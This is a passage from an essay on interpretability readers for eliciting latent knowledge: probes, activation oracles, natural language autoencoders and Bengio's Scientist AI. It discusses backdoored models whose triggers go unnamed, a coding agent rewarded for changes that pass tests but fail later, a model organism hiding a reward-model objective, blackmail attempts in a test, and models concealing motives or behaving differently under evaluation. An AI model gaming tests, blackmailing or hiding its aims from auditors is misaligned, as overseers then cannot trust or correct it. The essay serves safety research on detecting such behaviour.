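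So the model could put the line length into words, but it didn't need to when it was only breaking lines. Someone reading only the verbalizable part of the activations during the task would have missed the line length, though questioning the model would have made it appear. A linear probe may still be able to read the rest of an activation, because it doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary. The Jacobian lens also misses some concepts that need several tokens, and it lists words without showing how they relate.

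A hidden trigger could work like the line length. Linear probes could detect when the year had triggered Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models, but this requires only a consistent difference between triggered and untriggered activations. To state the trigger, a model has to connect the year with its own behaviour and put that connection into words, which training on insecure code doesn't directly reward. The model might still learn to do this, since Hewitt and colleagues note that models trained to make risky bets also become more likely to describe themselves with words like "risky", although nobody yet understands how reliably this happens. A model's failure to name a trigger is therefore poor evidence that it has none.

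### The case for shared concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, capable systems that learn about the same world tend to arrive at similar high-level concepts, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. The concept "tree", for example, lets a system predict many things without tracking every leaf. Training on human text is a further reason to expect shared concepts, because the model has to predict the writing of people who think in those terms. If the hypothesis is largely right, it will usually be possible to find a suitable word for what a model's activations represent.

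AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it was trained without any human games. The 2025 study also supports the hypothesis to some extent, because the new plans mostly combined ideas that players already knew, and strong players could learn many of them from a few examples.

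For language models, the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues are stronger evidence than a list of readable words would be. The Jacobian lens can return only tokens from the vocabulary, so its output always looks like language. But swapping the directions for the words it returned also changed the model's conclusions in sensible ways. When the model had to give the antonym of the Chinese word for "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long", so the model evidently used the same concept in both languages.

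These successes show that models have and use many human concepts, but not that they have few others. Different models could develop the same concepts as one another without sharing them with people. Gemma and Gemini both treated the word "lack" as meaning brevity, though both come from Google and may have learned the association from similar training. A high average overlap between model and human concepts is also not enough for an auditor, because a single unfamiliar concept could cause a harmful action.

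### How a reader could miss the dangerous part

Suppose reinforcement learning has repeatedly rewarded a coding agent for a pattern of changes that passes every test but causes failures months later. A natural language autoencoder would miss the problem only if the pattern had no simple English description and the agent's activations contained no related warning that the autoencoder could express, such as "fake" or "hidden". The autoencoder would also have to score well in training without describing the pattern.

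The last condition is easy to meet. An autoencoder that explains 70% of the variance leaves out 30%, which is more than the entire verbalizable part that Gurnee and colleagues measured. The omission wouldn't be visible, because the autoencoder always produces some text. Schut and colleagues describe one of their chess concepts as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which may be correct but wouldn't help anyone find the move. An equally vague description of the code changes, such as "reorganising error handling", would give an auditor no reason to look further.

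The activations are less likely to contain no warning at all, at least when an agent has to work out a deception in an unfamiliar situation. When Sonnet 4.5 took a version of the blackmail test, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening" before the model began to answer. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model mentioned a test in 3% of its responses instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

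The model organism in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* had learned to produce responses that biased reward models score highly, and the lens even found a trace of this hidden objective. At the start of the organism's answers to ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens showed "reward" or "bias", which it never showed for a version without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word. However, the organism had been trained on documents about reward-model bias, so it had already learned words for its objective.

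A habit that a model learned only through rewards might have no ready human words and require little reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour could bypass the verbalizable part of the model's processing, so their results are more reassuring about improvised schemes than about trained habits. To investigate a habit, auditors could borrow from the chess study and examine many cases in which the same unnamed direction is active. Unlike the grandmasters in that study, who could check their answers against AlphaZero's, the auditors would have to recognise the harm themselves.

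## What capabilities a translator needs

A more capable translator might recognise a harmful habit that a simpler one would describe only vaguely. But a very capable translator could have aims of its own, so developers would have to check it before using it to check anything else. Developers therefore need to know how much capability translation requires, and of what kind.

### Systems that choose outputs for their effects

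Alignment researchers worry most about consequentialist systems, which predict the effects of their possible outputs and choose those that serve a goal. The SmartVault as a whole is an example, because it searches for the actions whose predicted results score best. Its predictor need not be consequentialist, because it only has to predict what the camera will show, regardless of what anyone would prefer.

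Yoshua Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, treats the difference as a matter of degree. Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, calls a system agentic if it achieves its goals robustly, despite chance and even despite opponents. He proposes to measure agency by how unlikely random actions would be to achieve the same goal. For the game of Go, he supposes that only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and that a player has to find such a move about 100 times to win. Random play then succeeds with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, so

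agency = −log₂(10⁻²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits

The laws of physics would score zero, because they have no preference between outcomes.

Developers could trust a reader near the bottom of this scale without having to trust the system it checks. A consequentialist reader chooses its reports for their effects, as it does any other action. It might report "no deception" because the target's release would serve its own goal, and checking that report would take another reader with the same problem. A reader without goals can still be wrong, as a human simulator is, but it has no goal that would lead it to err in the cases that matter most.

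A translator without the abilities that make an AI system dangerous could be built before dangerous systems arrive. If translation required those abilities, nobody could build an adequate translator until then.

### The argument from narrowness

The argument that translation needs no consequentialist system combines three claims, which come from different debates.

One premise is that the target model has already worked out the answers the translator must report. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* comes closest to stating this, since it says the reporter should look up answers in the predictor instead of reasoning for itself. The predictor can learn things no person knows, because it is trained on sensor data that nobody has to understand. Finding out where a thief has taken the diamond may require advanced physics, but reporting a location the predictor has already worked out should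 require much less. The essay uses this idea to explain how a reporter's answers could go beyond human knowledge, but doesn't discuss whether the reporter would be safe.

Another premise is that training scores the reader on how well its output matches a text, a label or an activation, not on its effects in the world. Bengio makes a similar claim about predictors in general, under two conditions. The predictor must have no two-way interaction with the world during training, and training must not reward it for anticipating such interaction later. Otherwise it could reduce its future errors by influencing people, for example with biased predictions that lead its engineers to give it more computing power.

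The remaining premise is that a reader can be small or narrow. Researchers have disagreed about this since the early discussions of ELK.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A training score measures how good a network's outputs are, not how the network arrives at them, so a large network might learn to plan because planning helps. The premise about size is therefore more important than it may seem, because a small enough reader has no room for a plan, however it is trained.

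### Existing readers compared

The readers that researchers have built differ greatly in size, and the agents that use their output are more general still:

| System | Size and origin | Training | What it may see | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant; not a copy of anything | Labelled examples | One activation at a time | A score for one concept |
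| LatentQA decoder | A copy of the target | Questions about properties that researchers gave the target | Activations from a conversation, and a question | An answer in words |
| Activation oracle | Usually the target plus a small adapter | Neighbouring words, classification, and questions about instructions | One or more activations, their layer, and a question | An answer in words |
| Predictive concept decoder | A dictionary of 32,768 directions, and a copy of the target with an adapter | Predicting text, then questions about users | Up to 16 concepts per activation, and a question | An answer in words |
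| NLA verbalizer | A copy of the target | Imitating another model's guesses, then reinforcement learning on reconstruction | One activation | Four or five short passages |
| Auditing agent | A general commercial model | General training as an assistant | The target's answers, a reader's output, and sometimes training data | A report on the target |

Linear probes support the argument well. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so a probe for it consists of 4,097 numbers, about one for every two million weights in the model. The probe only multiplies and adds, so it can't predict the consequences of a report. When a probe separates true statements from false ones on subjects absent from its training data, this is also evidence that the target model did most of the computation needed to distinguish them, because the probe contains no information about those subjects.

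Readers that write sentences are fairly large models. An activation oracle's adapter, for example, works only with the whole target model, so the oracle has roughly the same abilities as its target. Researchers restrict the information some of these readers receive, which limits how much they can infer about a situation but doesn't reduce their general capabilities.

NLA verbalizers are the hardest case for the premise about training, because reinforcement learning rewards their text for its effect on another network, the reconstructor. The reward depends on the whole explanation, which runs to hundreds of tokens, so training could favour a verbalizer that plans its wording around the reconstructor's likely output. The private codes in Dingeto's small NLAs show that the two networks can adapt to each other in unwelcome ways.

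This kind of consequence is still very limited. The activations come from a fixed collection of texts, so nothing the verbalizer writes affects what it receives next. It also gets no reward for influencing a person, though it would if developers rewarded it for explanations that auditors found convincing.

Reinforcement learning may also be unnecessary for some kinds of translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the Claude Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four points in its training to answer questions about activations. All of them did better than a copy of Opus fine-tuned on the questions alone. But more reinforcement learning didn't steadily improve the results, and the version from before reinforcement learning sometimes did better than later ones. Models that had first learned to reproduce the words preceding an activation often did as well and took less compute to train.

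A bigger problem with the premise about training is that it considers only the reader's own training. A verbalizer starts with the weights of a model that developers have already trained to please users and complete tasks, so it also starts with any goals that training produced. For a verbalizer, the premise would have to cover all the training that shaped its weights.

The agents at the bottom of the table don't fit the argument. In the audit of the Haiku model organism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided what to ask, which activations to translate and which hypotheses to test to find a hidden motive. People could do this work instead, but only for a small part of what an NLA produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also hope to build more general readers that would answer questions, infer users' characteristics and predict the results of experiments on the target. These might be more useful than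 today's readers, but they would be even less like the narrow tool the argument describes.

### Access and ability

Even if a reader doesn't have to be small, it might still have to be no more capable than its target. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared models that explained themselves with models that explained others. They kept the target's weights fixed and fine-tuned either a separate copy of the target or a different model as the "explainer".

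In the main experiment, the explainers learned to describe directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in the activations of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, using existing descriptions as the correct answers. The researchers then tested the explainers on 1,550 new directions and on whole activations, which the explainers had never trained on. For the new directions, a language model rated how closely each description matched the existing one. For whole activations, another model used the description to predict where in a text a similar activation would appear. The score is the correlation between these predictions and where it did appear, multiplied by 100.

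| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to the target's | New directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | Identical at the start | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with conversion trained beforehand | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without it | Not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
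| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training as an explainer | Identical | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is much more capable than the target, but it explained the target less well than a copy of the target did. On whole activations, even an untrained copy did better than the trained 70B and Qwen models, although the untrained copy's score is the best of five attempts. Access to the target's representations evidently mattered more here than general ability.

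However, the explainer didn't have to be an exact copy of the target. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, did as well as the target itself. Much of the larger model's disadvantage came from receiving numbers in an unfamiliar arrangement. Its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a linear conversion from the target's activations to its own for the same text.

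Ability also mattered. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on new directions, compared with 43.5 for Gemma 2 9B itself and 34.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. So the best explainer may be a model closely related to the target that follows instructions better.

Familiarity with the target also reduced the need for training data. With 0.8% of the examples, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the test, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66%. This could be valuable in alignment, where correct labels are scarce. The labels in this experiment were unreliable. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest rating and attributed only about 27% of the failures to clear mistakes by the explainer. One existing label described a direction as standing for technical terms in computing, but the direction responded to phrases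 such as "rather than", and the explainer had correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

Li and colleagues found the same advantage when explainers had to predict the results of experiments. In one task, the target completed a sentence like "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer had to say whether the answer would change, and to what. In the other, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the explainer had to predict its answer without the hint. These are the percentages of exactly correct predictions:

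| Target | Task | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Replaced activations | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Removed hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Without training as explainers, neither model exceeded 9% on any of these tasks.

A further test suggests that an explainer doesn't get all its answers from the target's activations. On the task with replaced activations, Li and colleagues trained a version of the Qwen explainer that never received the activation. It was still right 59.9% of the time, more often than the Llama explainer that did receive it. The Qwen explainer, a copy of the target, seems to have had an advantage mostly because it would respond to the sentence much as the target would. A copy can repeat the target's processing as well as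 read the result, which makes it a better predictor of the target but isn't evidence that translation is simple.

Researchers also disagree about whether any of this amounts to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own representations, while a different model must first learn how those representations correspond to its own. Barez and colleagues see the success of readers that start from the target as indirect evidence that models already store much of what they need to interpret themselves. They also cite an experiment in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their word choices are) than at predicting that of other models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) likewise treats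 the question as unsettled.

Developers can choose a reader without settling this question. The architectural explanation fits the results with the linear conversion well, and it also implies that a model related to the target will usually be easier to train than an unrelated one. Li and colleagues tested only explainers with at least eight billion parameters, so their results don't show how small a related model could be.

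### A reader copied from its target

A translator copied from its target may share the target's flaws as well as its representations. If the target has learned to conceal something from people who investigate it, a translator that starts with the same weights might conceal the same thing. The prompt for the Claude verbalizers addresses them as "a meticulous AI researcher" conducting an important investigation, which makes it fairly clear that their text is meant for investigators.

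A target model may lie when asked whether it thinks it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA's verbalizer may report honestly even where the target would not, because it is rewarded for describing an activation as completely as possible.

How convincing this is depends on how much an omission lowers the verbalizer's reward. Suppose a concealed motive accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation. Leaving it out lowers FVE by at most 0.01 on that activation, and not at all on activations where the motive is absent. For the Claude NLAs, about 95% of the training texts resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. A copy that described everything accurately except its own concealed aims might hardly lower its average reward. Training would still push against the omission, but perhaps too weakly to remove it.

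The Haiku organism provides some reassuring evidence. Its NLA started from a model trained to hide its motive, yet the NLA's explanations revealed that motive and sometimes even named the invented Oxford study. Any habit of concealment the NLA inherited didn't fully carry over to the new task. But the original model had only learned to avoid confessing to users. A system that understood how developers build readers, and cared about the result, would be a harder test.

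Developers could also avoid making the reader an exact copy of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start the NLAs for their most capable models from an earlier stage of the target's training, either after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. A reader from an earlier stage would not inherit flaws that later training introduced, and Li and colleagues' result with Llama 3 8B suggests that the loss of accuracy could be small. It could still share flaws that were already present at that stage. A reader from a different family of models would be safer against those flaws but probably less accurate.

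Li and colleagues warn that people may come to trust such explanations too much, and they want developers to validate the explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also worry that a system that understands its own workings better could become better at deception, for instance by behaving differently when it recognises an evaluation. This second concern is a reason to use a separate explainer rather than train the model that people use to explain itself.

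### How complex a translation has to be

The examples so far involve models whose concepts people mostly share. Christiano and colleagues argued that for a system with very different concepts, a direct translator could become more complex without limit as the predictor grows. Taken alone, this argument would make ELK look hopeless and a small translator look impossible.

One reply is that the translator might grow without limit and still remain small compared with the predictor. If it always had 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, training both together would take little more compute than training the predictor alone. But the translator could still be large in absolute terms. For a predictor with ten trillion parameters, 0.1% is ten billion, which is more than Llama 3.1 8B has. A translator can therefore add little enough compute for ARC's purposes and still be too large for the argument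 from narrowness to apply.

There is also a reason to expect some limit. Suppose that a predictor "knows" a fact only if its computation uses the fact to make better predictions. The translator then has to deal only with the part of the predictor that does so:

translator's complexity ≤ complexity of the relevant part of the predictor + complexity of the human concepts

This is a hope and not a theorem, and it depends on a definition of knowledge that ARC never managed to make precise.

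Complexity also affects whether training finds the translator. If direct translation is complex enough, training may instead select a human simulator, even the Alignment Research Center's scrambled one.

Researchers at ARC and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another alignment theory group, disagreed about what a successful translator would be like. MIRI's researchers objected that understanding an alien mind probably takes a great deal of capability, and that people might first get this capability from the systems they needed to check. A translator good enough for the task might then contain dangerous machinery itself and also need to be aligned.

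ARC's side replied that their reporter would learn alongside the predictor, rather than being a separate intelligence that deciphers a finished system. Gradient descent changes the predictor in small steps, so after each step the reporter would only have to update a translation that was accurate before the step.

This reply depends on where new abilities come from. Culture greatly expanded human abilities while human genes hardly changed, and an AI system might similarly develop new concepts by some route other than gradient descent, faster than a reporter could follow. ARC's side accepted that such routes exist but asked for an example of a specific computation that a reporter couldn't keep up with.

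Current readers give limited support to the gradual approach. An NLA often still works after developers fine-tune its target model, which suggests that small changes to a model need only small changes to its reader. But researchers have tested this only on modest changes to models trained on human text, and there is no comparable evidence about a system that quickly acquires concepts people lack.

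### A predictor that answers in words

Bengio proposes to do without a separate reader. His "Scientist AI" would be a predictor whose variables are themselves statements in ordinary language, so that people could ask it about any of them directly. Training would bring its answers close to the Bayesian posterior:

*Q*(*Y* | *X*) ≈ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*)

Here *Y* is a statement, *X* the context and *D* all the data. *P* is the probability an ideal reasoner would give *Y*, and *Q* is the network's estimate.

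Much of what people write is false, so a preparatory step rewrites the training data as statements that are certainly true. A proven theorem can appear as "*X* is true", while a social media post or a claim in a scientific paper becomes "someone wrote *X*". The predictor then has to account for why someone wrote *X*, and one possible reason is that *X* is true. After training, users phrase their questions in the "*X* is true" form to get the predictor's estimate of whether *X* is true instead of an imitation of what a person would say.

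Bengio also argues that training is unlikely to produce an agentic predictor by chance, because such predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. This argument works only if nothing in the training favours agency. Winning strategies at Go are just as rare, but training finds them because it rewards winning. Bengio therefore needs his two conditions about interaction with the world, and he believes developers can meet both with reasonable training procedures.

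The predictor would not have to report everything it has learned. Bengio treats it as a classifier that outputs "true", "false" or "unknown". In the worst case, it would output "unknown" for some questions whose answers it could compute, so ELK would remain unsolved. But he argues that with enough data and computation, its confident answers would be reliable. Developers could then use it as a guardrail that blocks an action unless the predictor is confident that the action is safe.

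Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the questions would have to be about probabilities. For example, the SmartVault's owners could ask whether a plan's probability of losing the diamond is below 1%, which is either true or false given the data. If the answer was "false" or "unknown", the vault would not carry out the plan. Such a guardrail could be safe but of little use if the answer was "unknown" for most unfamiliar plans.

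The guarantee also depends heavily on the first step. If the people who prepare the data sometimes label "the diamond is on the pedestal" as certain because the camera shows it, the predictor could learn to be confident whenever those people would be, and would then fail on a flawless fake just as a human simulator would. Labelling only "the camera shows a diamond" as certain would avoid this error but leave fewer factual statements to learn from. Bengio acknowledges that these will be scarce, and hopes that the predictor can infer more of them as explanations for what people write.

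This approach drops the assumption that the safe tool is small. The predictor would learn from the same data as the most capable current models, and its safety would depend on how developers train it. Asked which part was most likely to be difficult, Bengio said that the meaning of the statements might drift from ordinary usage during training. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't rule it out. He suggests checking whether statements have the same meaning in the predictor as in an ordinary language model, though this would be least informative on subjects where the predictor is more capable than the ordinary model.
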